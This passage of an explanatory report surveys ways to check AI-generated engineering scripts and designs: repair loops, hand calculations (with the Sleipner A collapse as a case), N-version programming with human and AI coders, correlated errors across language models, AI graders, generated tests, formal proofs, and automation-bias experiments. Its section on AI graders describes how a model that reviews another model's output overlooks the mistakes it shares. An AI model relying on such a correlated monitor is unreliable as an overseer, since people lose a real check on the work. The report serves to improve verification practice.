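Luo and colleagues tested the system on 44 design problems, using DeepSeek V4:

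| Type of structure | Problems | Complied without repair | Complied with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simply supported beam | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| Cantilever | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| Continuous beam | 9 | 55.6% | 100% |
| Truss | 6 | 0% | 100% |
| Frame | 9 | 0% | 93.3% |
| All | 44 | 56.8% | 98.6% |

Dividing the work among several AI agents made no difference by itself. A single prompt to one model also gave 56.8 percent. When the researchers switched to Claude Sonnet 4.6 for five of the problems, all 15 runs complied, as they had with DeepSeek. They attribute the improvement to the checks rather than the choice of model, but acknowledge that the comparison was small.

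The system also handled its failures well. Of 440 runs with repair, about six, all frames, ended with a design that broke a limit. Resizing the members could not fix these designs because the problem lay in how the members were arranged. The system marked the designs as failed and listed the remaining violations for an engineer.

However, the 98.6 percent is the share of designs that passed the system's own checker. A wrong limit in the checker or a wrong input could leave the figure unchanged. If the system analysed the floor beam with a quarter of its load, the calculated deflection would be 7 mm, and the third layer would pass it.

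The repaired designs also used 5.8 percent less material on average, and the mean of their lowest safety factors fell from 10.4 to 6.7. That is still a large margin, and saving material was one of the aims, but a smaller margin leaves less room for a load that everyone overlooked.

### The loss of Sleipner A

The Sleipner A accident shows what can happen when a computer analysis is wrong and nobody checks it by hand. On August 23, 1991, a crew was lowering the gas platform's concrete base into a Norwegian fjord to fit its deck when a wall failed. Water rushed in faster than the pumps could remove it, and the base sank and broke up. Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000), in *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, put the total loss at about $700 million.

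The base was a cluster of 24 hollow cells that kept it afloat. The small triangular spaces between the cells were open at the top and filled with water as the base went down. The water pressed on the walls, and one wall failed in shear where it joined its neighbours, meaning that one part of the concrete slid past the next.

The designers had used finite element analysis, which divides a structure into small pieces and calculates the forces in each. According to *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), an exercise from the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, the analysis underestimated the shear by some 45 percent. A hand calculation gives the correct value. The wall acts like a beam under a uniform load, so the shear at each end is half the total load, as each reaction was half the load on the floor beam.

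In NAFEMS's simplified geometry, the wall spans 5 m. The pressure under 65 m of water is about 650 kN/m², so each metre of the wall's height carries 650 × 5 = 3,250 kN, and the shear at each end is half that, about 1,600 kN. A result 45 percent too low would be about 900 kN, and adding the forces at the two ends would show that almost half the load was missing.

A test on a known case, such as a rectangular beam, might not have revealed the problem and could have led an engineer to trust the software too much. NAFEMS shows that a common way of reading shear from the results is accurate for rectangular pieces under this kind of load. With distorted pieces like those in the Sleipner model, the method was off by 48 percent even where it took its reading, and by 62 percent at the end of the wall.

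After the accident, Collins and Vecchio analysed the wall with a more advanced finite element program developed at the University of Toronto. It predicted failure under 62 m of water, close to the estimated 65 m at which the wall had failed. Predicting the failure depth required a detailed model of how reinforced concrete cracks, but calculating the correct shear required only the load and the span.

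Correcting the shear might not have saved the platform. The wall had to withstand 70 m of water with a safety factor of 1.5, so it had to be strong enough for 105 m. The formula in the Norwegian concrete code predicted failure at 120 m. On those figures, an engineer who calculated the right shear by hand and then applied the code's formula would still have passed the wall. A hand calculation can expose a wrong force, but it won't reveal an error in a strength formula that the engineer trusts and uses.

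Collins and colleagues nevertheless recommend that engineers always make simple hand calculations, to check the computer and to understand which parts of a design are critical. They note that the errors had passed through expensive and very formal quality assurance. The designers returned to slide-rule-era methods for the replacement. They had designed the whole structure by hand, and contractors had built most of it, before the new computer results arrived.

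### Reports from practice

A search for CROSS reports involving AI-generated calculations found none, but CROSS receives reports about other computer models. In *What we're learning from CROSS*, Livesey (2025), CROSS's head of operations, discusses one about a concrete floor slab in a large house. Livesey notes that nobody had made basic hand calculations or independently reviewed the model.

CROSS Report 886 describes a slab that supported a blockwork wall, which the designer had modelled as concrete. When the designer transferred the slab to a second program, that program treated the wall as a very stiff beam helping to hold the slab up. It therefore underestimated both the deflection and the steel reinforcement the slab needed. The builders cast the slab with about half the necessary reinforcement, and the wall above it cracked badly. To repair it, workers had to take down ceilings and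 reroute services so they could install a heavy steel beam under the wall.

Adding up the reactions would probably not have exposed this mistake, because a wall that is too stiff changes how the load reaches the supports but not the total load. A hand calculation that treated the wall only as a weight on the slab would have shown that the slab needed far more steel. CROSS also suggests a quick check of the stresses in the modelled wall, which blockwork could not have carried.

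## Using a second AI model, generated tests or proofs as the check

A hand calculation takes time, and the analyst has to know how to do one. It is much quicker to have a second AI model write its own script for the same job and compare the two outputs. If both scripts pass the same ramps, the analyst has some reason to trust the result, but how much depends on how often the two models make the same mistake. Researchers studied this question in human programmers forty years ago.

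### Twenty-seven programs for one job

In N-version programming, separate teams each write their own version of the same program, a computer runs all the versions at once, and the majority answer is used. Its supporters assumed that versions written independently would fail independently. Some proposed comparing the outputs of two versions on huge numbers of inputs without working out the correct answers, much as an analyst does when comparing two generated scripts.

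Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. At two universities, 27 students each wrote a program from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which decides from radar points whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

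Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 percent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, while independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 127 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared faults came from gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case, although Knight and Leveson considered the specification clear. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

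About half of the faults involved more than one program. Knight and Leveson suggest this may be because compilers and tests remove the unusual mistakes first and leave the ones that people tend to share. If so, an analyst who has fixed every crash in a generated script may likewise be left with the errors that a second script is most likely to repeat.

Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answers them. The original paper had claimed only that the method is less reliable than predicted by calculations that assume the versions fail independently, not that it is useless.

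### The same job for AI agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. The study used 23 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to write programs in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. On a million new inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, but two or more failed on the same input in 429 cases, compared with a predicted 115.

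The most common shared mistake was again geometric. Two of the launch conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 8, two programs with this fault will both wrongly report that the points do not fit.

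Comparing the outputs of two of these programs can expose faults. Of the 777 possible pairs with at least one faulty program, 121 had two programs that failed on exactly the same inputs, so a comparison would probably have shown nothing. In the other 656 pairs, or 84 percent, the programs would have produced different outputs on at least one of the million inputs, exposing a fault.

That is a good argument for a second script, but it relies on a test with a million inputs, and most of the faulty programs failed on only a few hundred of them. If a fault affects 400 inputs in a million, a comparison on 700 random inputs has about a one-in-four chance of including at least one of them. Testing inputs near a limit, or of an unusual type, makes the comparison more likely to include one.

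Switching to a different company's agent helped only a little. Among pairs of faulty programs, 65 percent of those from the same agent system failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55 percent of those from different systems. The choice of agent mattered more than using a mix of agents, since none of the 11 programs by OpenAI's Codex that passed the 200 tests failed on any of the million inputs.

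Ron and colleagues also let every group of three programs vote. The average fell from 387 failures per million for a single program to 131 for a group, which they consider strong evidence that the method is useful. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of the failures, and much of the improvement came from outvoting it. Voting could not help where two of the three programs had the same fault.

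### How often models choose the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured shared mistakes across many more models. One of their data sets contains the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with the third of the time expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options.

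More accurate models shared more of their errors. Two models from the same company also shared more errors, but only by about 2 percentage points after Kim and colleagues adjusted for accuracy. The difference was about 7 points in a second data set of 349 models. An analyst who checks a script with another company's model therefore gains some independence, but not much.

These were exam questions rather than engineering scripts, and stronger models have since replaced the ones that answered them. Some evidence suggests that models differ more when writing code. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026) examined 86,726 faulty programs written by seven models and found that error types varied strongly from model to model. But all of those programs failed to compile or crashed, which an analyst would notice without a second model.

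If two scripts give only a yes/no verdict on a door and both are wrong, they always agree, even if their mistakes are unrelated, because there is only one wrong answer. Matching numbers are better evidence, because two unrelated mistakes rarely produce the same deflection to the nearest millimetre. It therefore helps to have both scripts print the width they measured and the limit they used for every door. If one reports a width of 34 inches and the other 36, at least one script is wrong, even if both pass the door.

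### What agreement is worth

Suppose two scripts each give the wrong yes/no verdict on 20 percent of elements. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent and both are right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent. They agree on 68 percent, and the share of those agreements that are wrong is

0.04 ÷ 0.68 ≈ 5.9%

Now suppose that the two scripts are wrong together on 12 percent of elements. Each is then wrong by itself on another 8 percent, so they disagree on 16 percent and agree on 84 percent. The share of agreements that are wrong rises to

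0.12 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 14.3%

For 100 elements, the two cases look like this:

| | Independent errors | Errors that often coincide |
|---|---|---|
| Both scripts right | 64 | 72 |
| Both scripts wrong | 4 | 12 |
| Scripts disagree | 32 | 16 |
| Share of agreements that are wrong | 5.9% | 14.3% |

The scripts in the last column agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are correct. An analyst who sees few disagreements cannot tell from that alone whether the scripts are accurate or contain the same mistakes.

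The second script still helps the analyst find errors. Measuring the 16 elements on which the scripts disagree reveals 8 of the first script's 20 errors, while measuring 16 elements chosen at random would reveal about three.

### Giving both models the same prompt

A mistake in the prompt moves the figures closer to those in the last column. Suppose a building has 900 doors, and the prompt contains a wrong limit that makes any script following it wrong on 100 of them. On the other 800, two scripts each make independent mistakes 10 percent of the time. Each script is then wrong on 100 + 80 = 180 doors, or 20 percent. Both are wrong on 100 + 8 = 108 doors, or 12 percent, as in the last column.

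With a third script, a majority vote would be wrong on about 122 doors instead of 180. But adding more scripts would never bring that number below 100, because they would all use the same wrong limit.

The second model can be a more useful check if the analyst doesn't show it the original prompt. In the ramp example, the analyst could ask what maximum slope the ADA standards set for a ramp in a new building, without mentioning 1:10. An answer of 1:12 would reveal the misreading. The Houston students learned to give a second model the same problem, which would have helped them less if their wording already contained the mistake.

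The answer still needs a section number that the analyst can look up, because models learn partly from websites, and some of those give outdated figures, such as the size of the required exit door.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) points out that AI models could largely remove a key barrier to N-version programming, the expense of writing several versions. For a ramp check, a second script takes a few minutes.

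Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals, and the lights turned red whenever their results differed. An analyst can likewise treat a disputed ramp as unresolved until someone has measured it and read the rule. Asking one of the models to settle the disagreement would discard a useful warning and leave the analyst relying on a single model again.

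### AI models as graders

The second model can also read the first model's script and judge it. This is less work than comparing two sets of results, but the second model may make the same mistake as the first and so miss it.

Kim and colleagues showed how this distorts scores by using one model's answers as the marking key for other models and comparing the marks with the true accuracy. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it had given the same one. It also underrated more accurate models. The AI grader of the 450 construction-safety scripts, which worked without the text of the OSHA rules, was vulnerable to the same problem.

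AI graders also miss faults in more formal work. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) cites a study in which AI models wrote precise conditions for what a program should output. Some conditions accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones, and AI graders missed a quarter of these failures.

Ordinary code is a better check for anything it can compare exactly. Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, argue that a model checking its own output inherits the biases that caused its errors. Their system for reports on damaged medical devices uses fixed rules to compare numbers, dates and identifiers with the source, and uses AI methods only for free text. It detected over 83 percent of unsupported numbers, dates and identifiers, and 72 percent of invented statements. A similar comparison would have caught the error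 in the report that listed the same doors as both 0.70 m and 0.78 m wide, since at most one of those widths can match the building model.

AI reviewers can still be useful. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with software that runs but breaks the rules it should follow, a fault much like a silent failure. Automated tools rarely detect such faults. Of four ways of using AI models to find them, the simplest worked best, so an analyst may not need an elaborate set-up to get a useful review.

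A second model's review is more convincing alongside a check against something outside the models. In Andrews and Zhang's *Formalizing CPython* (2026), AI agents rewrote functions from the standard Python program in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Each rewrite counted only if an agent that had not written it accepted it and it matched real Python on tens of thousands of inputs. The agents had completed 4,071 functions by November and produced 418 bug reports about Python itself. A new ramp script has no working original to match, so its results would have to be compared with an expert's verdicts on a set of ramps.

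### Tests by the model that wrote the script

Coding agents can write and run tests for their own scripts before returning them, so an analyst may receive a script with a note that all its tests passed. A test consists of an input and an expected result. If the model wrote both, the expected result may contain the same error as the script.

The guardrail script shows how a generated test can repeat a script's error. The script compared the rail's strength with the worker's weight, although the rule requires 200 pounds whatever the worker weighs. A model that made the same mistake might write a test with a 112-pound rail and a 110-pound worker, with "strong enough" as the expected result. The script would pass the test, and the analyst would see a dangerously wrong result marked as correct.

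Tests like these are better at finding slips in the code, where the script does something other than what the model intended, but they can miss slips too. The faulty ramp script compared angles in degrees with 8.33, the limit in percent. If the model writes a test ramp with a stored slope of 5.71 degrees, the script wrongly passes it and the test exposes the fault. If the model enters the same slope as 10 percent, the script correctly flags the ramp and the test succeeds, but the script would still pass the real ramp in the clinic, whose slope is in degrees.

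None of the engineering studies described so far measured how often a model's own tests catch its faults and how often they accept faulty behaviour as correct. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, provides the nearest evidence that generated tests find real faults. Their AI agent worked out general properties that code should have, then tested them on many automatically generated inputs. It found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, three of the most widely used Python packages. However, the agent was testing established packages rather than a script it had just written, and the researchers checked its findings extensively by hand before reporting them.

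A property can be useful even when nobody knows the correct answer for a particular input. The guardrail test that changed only the worker's weight relied on one such property. Another is that doubling the load on the floor beam should double its deflection. But all three faulty beam scripts would pass that test, because the calculated deflection still doubles when the script has the wrong load, stiffness or supports. The analyst has to ask which mistakes a property could expose.

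A large number of tests does not make up for a poor choice of inputs. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, all 48 programs had passed 200 random tests with correct expected results, but 21 still contained faults. About 92 percent of the time, 200 random tests will miss a fault that affects 400 inputs in a million.

The analyst can sensibly take the expected results from the published rule, or from expert labels like those of Anand and colleagues, and have the AI write the code that runs the tests.

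### Proofs that a computer can check

Formal verification can cover every input a program is permitted to receive, whereas a test covers only one. Someone writes a specification, a mathematical statement of what the program should do, and then proves that the program meets it for all those inputs. A small program called a proof checker confirms that each step of the proof follows from the ones before.

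Proof checking suits AI models well. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. Unlike an AI grader's approval, which is an opinion, a proof that passes the checker is valid no matter who or what wrote it.

The main obstacle to formal verification used to be labour. Tolmach and Klaus cite seL4, an operating-system core of about 8,700 lines of code that took experts years to verify. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the verification company Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

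Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source Libraries* (2026) describes how Anthropic and Theorem turned existing fuzz tests into specifications. Fuzz tests run a library on large numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Each specification states that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude then wrote 180 million lines of proofs, which a checker called Rocq verified. In the process, Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

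*Pre-QED* (2026), which appears to describe the same project, states that the proofs need essentially no manual review if the checker and the computer it runs on are sound. People still need to review the test programs and the exact statements proved, because the proofs establish only what these specify. EconoTimes similarly notes that the results cover 239 specified test programs in a simplified model of a computer, and that the libraries may have other bugs.

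### What the specification has to get right

A proof that the ramp script never crashes would be of little use to the analyst, because a script that calls every ramp compliant could satisfy it. A useful specification has to include the safety rule. For new buildings, it might state that for every ramp,

the script flags the ramp if and only if 12 × rise > length

The script that confuses degrees with percent cannot be proved correct. It does not flag a ramp that rises 1 metre over a length of 10 metres, which breaks the rule because that rise needs a length of at least 12 metres. An attempt to prove that the script meets its specification would fail, and the failure could lead the checker to the error even if nobody had thought of testing such a ramp.

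However, if the analyst believes the limit is 1:10, the specification will contain 10 instead of 12. The script with the wrong limit then meets the specification, and the checker accepts the proof. The proof also cannot reveal an outdated slope in the building model, or a sloping corridor that the specification leaves out because it covers only "every ramp".

An AI model that writes the specification can introduce further errors. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification services, describe a test in which a model was asked to translate the deliberately false statement that if 3^*x* = 5, then 3^(*x*+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model's translation restricted *x* to whole numbers. No whole number satisfies 3^*x* = 5, so the false statement has no counterexample and can be proved. Similarly, "All ramps compliant" is true of a building model in which the designer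 drew every ramp as a floor, because there are no ramp objects to fail the check.

Such errors are common. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, an AI agent's translations of graduate-level mathematics were formally acceptable 89.5 percent of the time but faithful to the original only 60.5 percent.

Proving a Python script correct is also difficult because Python has no precise written definition. Andrews and Zhang had covered 16 percent of the standard Python program by November 2026. A full proof for the clinic script would also need a formal description of the design software that supplies the ramps. For now, a few well-chosen reference cases are far more practical for a job this small.

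Writing the specification can be worthwhile even if nobody attempts a proof, because it reduces a page of Python to one line that a person can compare with the published standard. A colleague who has never seen the prompt and cannot program could look up the ramp rule and notice a 10 where there should be a 12.

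## Experiments on automation bias and on checking one's own work

Whichever check an analyst uses, a person eventually has to decide whether to believe a result. Two groups of experiments measure how well people do this. One group covers automation bias, which psychologists have studied mostly with simulated flights, and the other covers people looking for mistakes in their own spreadsheets, code and essays. A search found no experiments in which engineers checked scripts they had prompted themselves, so the evidence comes from similar tasks.

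### An aid that was sometimes silent

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known automation-bias experiments in 1999 and 2000. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes two of them. In the first, 80 students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They had to follow a moving target with a joystick and press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on the map or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 such events in all.

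Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, and said that the map and gauges were always right.

The aid did not report six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, or 41 percent. Students without it missed 0.18, or 3 percent, so the events were not hard to notice. On six other events, the aid gave an instruction that conflicted with the map or gauges. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

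Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. But their misses were concentrated on the events that the aid had also missed, which are the worst ones to miss in a safety check.

General distrust of the aid did not protect the students. They guessed that it announced 81 percent of events, when it announced 94 percent. Students who felt that the aid had let them hand over responsibility made more errors of both kinds. They reported this feeling after the flights, so it may have resulted from how they had worked rather than caused it.

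An analyst checking a ramp script has some advantages over these students. A gauge in the simulation returned to normal after ten seconds, but a ramp that is too steep stays that way, so the analyst has more time to notice it. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention, as the joystick did here. An analyst with nothing else to do might therefore be more vigilant. But the students could see the correct reading on the same screen, while the analyst has to open the building model and measure the ramp.

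### A second person, a reminder and a warning

The second experiment tested several remedies. Of its 144 students, 48 flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. In each pair, the copilot helped to watch for events and also worked through multiplication problems. The researchers varied the training, and for half of the crews they added the word "Verify" to each of the aid's instructions. There were again six silent events and six wrong instructions:

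| Remedy | Effect on missed events | Effect on wrong instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| A second crew member | None detected | None detected |
| "Verify" on the screen | None detected | None detected |
| Training that they must verify every instruction | None detected | None detected |
| The same training plus an explanation of both kinds of error | None detected | 2.59 of 6, against 3.84 with ordinary training |

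The pairs watched the same screen and used the same aid, and each student may have relied on the other to notice problems. Skitka cites research on "social loafing", the tendency to try less hard in a group. In one such experiment, which involved spotting brief flashes on a screen, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. An analyst and a colleague who look at the line "All ramps compliant" together are in much the same position as the pairs.

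The "Verify" prompt resembles the reminders in AI products to check the answer. It had no measurable effect even though checking took only a glance at a gauge.

Explaining automation bias to students reduced how often they followed the aid's wrong instructions, but not how often they missed problems when the aid was silent, perhaps because only a wrong instruction gave them something to check. Even the students who received the explanation followed 43 percent of the wrong instructions. This is consistent with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, if "prevent" means eliminate. They found the bias in both teams and individuals.

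### Accountability

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots in simulated "glass cockpits", where computer screens replace most of the dials. Making pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect on their errors. However, pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance and their use of the automation were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers found this pattern only afterwards, and careful pilots may simply check more and feel more responsible.

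Imposed accountability worked better on students than on professional pilots. In another experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students made fewer automation-bias errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Pilots may already feel so much responsibility that an experimenter can do little to increase it. If so, an engineer who signs the drawings may resemble the pilots, and a student who gets full marks for any script that runs has more room to improve.

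The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing expected signals that had not been there. An analyst who recalls measuring the ramps may be wrong in the same way, so a written measurement is better evidence than memory.

### Programmers and wrong output from AI models

Newer experiments use AI output in place of cockpit instructions. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers judged AI-written assertions. An assertion is a line of code that specifies a condition that must be true when the program reaches it. An assertion in a ramp script might require every ramp's length to be greater than zero.

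The programmers judged 74 percent of the correct assertions accurately but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, which is about as well as they would have done by guessing if each judgment was a simple yes or no. They were about equally confident in both cases, so their confidence did not help identify which judgments to trust.

These rates make a programmer's approval surprisingly weak evidence. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 assertions are wrong. The programmers would approve 74 percent of the 900 correct ones, or 666, and 51 percent of the 100 wrong ones, or 51. The share of approved assertions that are wrong is

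51 ÷ (666 + 51) ≈ 7.1%

Before the review, it was 10 percent. The review also rejects 234 correct assertions, which someone then has to look at again.

Unlike the programmers in that experiment, the students in the Auckland programming lab wrote the prompts themselves, which makes the lab the closest thing to a test of an analyst's self-check. Pădurean and colleagues warned the students that the AI was likely to make mistakes and told them to read its code carefully. But the students could also see which tests had failed, so the lab can't show how many of them would have accepted a faulty program that showed no sign of being wrong.

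Researchers could test whether writing the prompt makes an engineer a worse checker by giving each participant a faulty script generated from either their own prompt or a stranger's. The scripts would need to contain the same faults in both groups, and the researchers would need a list of the correct verdicts. They could then compare how many faults each group found.

### A survey of developers in Bangladesh

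*Why Johnny Can't Vibe* surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh, mostly professional software engineers, who used AI coding assistants. All but one reported that they had at some point accepted AI-generated code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Most (73 percent) checked code by running it and looking at the output. Only 27 percent used unit tests (small tests of individual parts of a program), and 21 percent had a colleague review the code.

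Respondents who read generated code more carefully reported accepting buggy code less often (correlation −0.53). They were also less likely to accept code because it "looks right" (correlation −0.68).

The researchers warn that these are exploratory correlations, not estimates of cause and effect. Respondents rated both their own reading and their own bugs, and conscientious people may report careful reading and also report fewer bugs for other reasons. The link could also be stronger than it appears, since someone who barely reads the code may never learn about some of its bugs. The survey therefore can't show how many bugs an analyst would avoid by reading scripts more carefully.

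The researchers also watched 14 developers build a small application with AI and asked them partway through to explain, fix or change part of it. How quickly they responded depended on whether they had written or deliberately read the code, not on seniority. Three could not find the relevant code.

Two others had typed very little but were just as quick as those who had written everything themselves. Their teams used a shared instruction file that made the AI arrange code in a structure they already knew. An engineering office could similarly have the AI put the inputs, the limit and the comparison in the same places in every script. An analyst who can't program would then at least know where to look for the 1:12.

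Some developers accepted code for reasons largely unrelated to its quality. One kept output he doubted because he had already paid for it and planned to fix any bugs later. A survey respondent skimmed a change and approved it because the AI had confidently summarized all the unusual cases it claimed to handle.

### Spreadsheets that their authors checked

Long before AI models wrote scripts, people in offices were writing small programs in the form of spreadsheets and checking them alone. Panko (1996), in *Hitting the Wall*, had 72 business students build a spreadsheet to calculate a bid for a garden-sized wall. The wall is 20 feet long, 6 feet high and 2 feet thick. Two people build it in three eight-hour days for $10 an hour each, plus 20 percent for benefits. Brick costs $2 per cubic foot, and the builder adds a profit margin of 30 percent. For the brick wall, the correct calculation is

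labor = 2 × 3 × 8 × $10 × 1.2 = $576

materials = 20 × 6 × 2 × $2 = $480

bid = ($576 + $480) × 1.3 ≈ $1,373

Of the 72 spreadsheets, 27 were wrong. They contained 30 errors, and in 11 of these the student forgot that the crew had two people. This omission halves the labor cost and gives a bid of about $998, which is 27 percent too low but looks reasonable. Rechecking the arithmetic would not reveal it, because every multiplication is correct. In all, 17 of the 30 errors were omissions.

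Panko later gave most of the students 20 minutes of instruction in finding errors and returned their spreadsheets without telling them whether the spreadsheets contained any errors. Of the 19 participants with a faulty spreadsheet, only three corrected it, and 12 changed nothing.

In other researchers' earlier experiments, people found about half of the errors planted in spreadsheets they had not built. Panko suggests that the thinking that leads someone to make an error may also keep them from seeing it later. That is plausible, but the experiments involved different people and different spreadsheets. Planted errors may also be easier to find. Panko's students had already been able to correct whatever they noticed while building their spreadsheets, and no mistyped numbers remained, so the errors left were ones they had already overlooked.

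Suppose one of the 11 students who forgot the second worker had compared bids with a randomly chosen classmate who had built a separate spreadsheet. Only 10 of the other 71 students had made the same mistake, so the two bids would have differed at least 86 percent of the time. The students would then have known that something was wrong, though they would still have had to work out which bid was right. This supports having a colleague work out the answer from the published rule instead of reading through the analyst's version.

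### One's own text and other people's

Proofreading experiments compare checking one's own work with checking someone else's more directly. In one, students wrote an essay about student life and looked for errors 20 minutes later. They found fewer errors in their own essays than in strangers' essays. But they found more errors in a stranger's essay if they had first read an error-free version of it, so some familiarity helped. A second experiment, with a two-week gap, suggested that people miss errors in their own text because they are extremely familiar with it, not because they wrote it.

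A generated script does not fit neatly into either group because the analyst wrote the prompt but not the code. Rereading the prompt is like proofreading one's own essay. Reading the published rule before the script is closer to seeing the correct version of a stranger's essay before proofreading it, which helped proofreaders.

But knowing what a program is supposed to do can also mislead a reader, as it misled many of the students in the experiment by Zi and colleagues. A reader has to trace what code does to find its errors, which aren't visible on the page as an essay's are. The evidence is therefore mixed on whether knowing the right answer helps.

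### Checking separately before comparing

The two-person crews did no better than individuals, but *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999) found a clear benefit from working in groups. Sixty students first worked alone to inspect a spreadsheet with eight planted errors, then inspected it again in groups of three. Individuals found 63 percent of the errors and groups found 83 percent.

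The groups found no new errors in their meetings. All of the improvement came from combining what the members had found separately, and one group lost an error that a member had found. That may explain the difference from the cockpit crews, who watched the same screen at the same time and never made separate lists. Experienced programmers seem to benefit in the same way. When 59 of them tested a small program by seven methods, the most effective methods were those in which two people tested it separately and then pooled their findings.

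Panko's groups did less well than three unrelated checkers would have. If each person had a 37 percent chance of missing any given error, independently of the others, the chance that all three would miss it would be

0.37 × 0.37 × 0.37 ≈ 5%

The groups would then have found 95 percent of the errors instead of 83 percent. Some errors were hard for everyone to find, much as the 27 anti-missile programs tended to fail on the same inputs. Still, working in groups helped most with the types of error that individuals found hardest. People working alone also overestimated how many of the errors they had found.

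Groups can also help when people create a spreadsheet. In an earlier experiment that Panko cites, business students working alone made errors in 5.5 percent of cells, and teams of four made errors in 2.0 percent. These teams worked together from the start, so a group can help even if its members don't work separately first. Still, separate work is an easy precaution when checking a generated script. The analyst and a colleague can each list the ramps they think break the rule before either sees the other's list or the script's output. Where engineering rules require a second person, this order makes better use of that person's time.

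### A clean report and a list of flags

If a ramp is too steep, the line "All ramps compliant" combines the two failures in the flight experiments. It does not report the steep ramp, just as the aid failed to report on some of the gauges, and it makes a false statement that a measurement would contradict, just as the gauges contradicted the aid's wrong instructions. The line also gives no separate verdict for each ramp, so an analyst who might have questioned a doubtful one never sees it.

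A list of flags directs the analyst's attention to the flagged elements and away from any violations the script missed. Explaining automation bias might reinforce this. The students who received the explanation became better at rejecting wrong instructions but missed as many unannounced events as before. An analyst with the same training might remove more false alarms from a list of 30 flagged doors and still not look at the other 670.

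An analyst's expectations also affect how hard they look for a mistake. In *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, Ferman and Finamor (2025) studied applicants for research jobs at a large international economic organization who wrote code for an assessment. The researchers randomly varied the task so that a simple coding error would produce either an expected or an unexpected result. Applicants were almost 20 percent more likely to detect the error when the result was unexpected.

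The applicants wrote this code themselves and had a strong reason to get it right. Their situation was close to an analyst's self-check, except that no AI model wrote the code. An analyst who checks a finished design usually expects it to comply, so a script error that flags compliant ramps is a surprise, while one that hides violations gives the result the analyst expected.

Suppose 100 analysts have scripts that wrongly clear a steep ramp and another 100 have scripts that wrongly flag a good one. If 50 of the first group find the error, a 20 percent higher rate means 60 of the second group do. Checking has then removed more than half of the errors, but 50 of the remaining scripts hide a violation, which is the dangerous kind of error, while 40 raise a false alarm. An inspector who expects to find violations might instead miss more of the false alarms.

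Changing the script's output can reduce the problem. If the script lists every ramp with its rise, length and slope, starting with the steepest, the analyst has a particular ramp to check even when all of them pass. For the clinic's 700 doors, a list of the ten closest to the limit would be manageable. A skipped door would not appear on that list, so the script should also print the number of doors it tested.

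### Writing down an answer first

Analysts could also record what they expect before they see the output. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (Huang, Xiao and Wang, 2026) proposes a similar procedure for accountants. The accountant records an independent estimate, sees the AI's answer with links to its sources, checks the evidence and reasoning, and then documents their conclusion and why they accepted or rejected the AI's advice.

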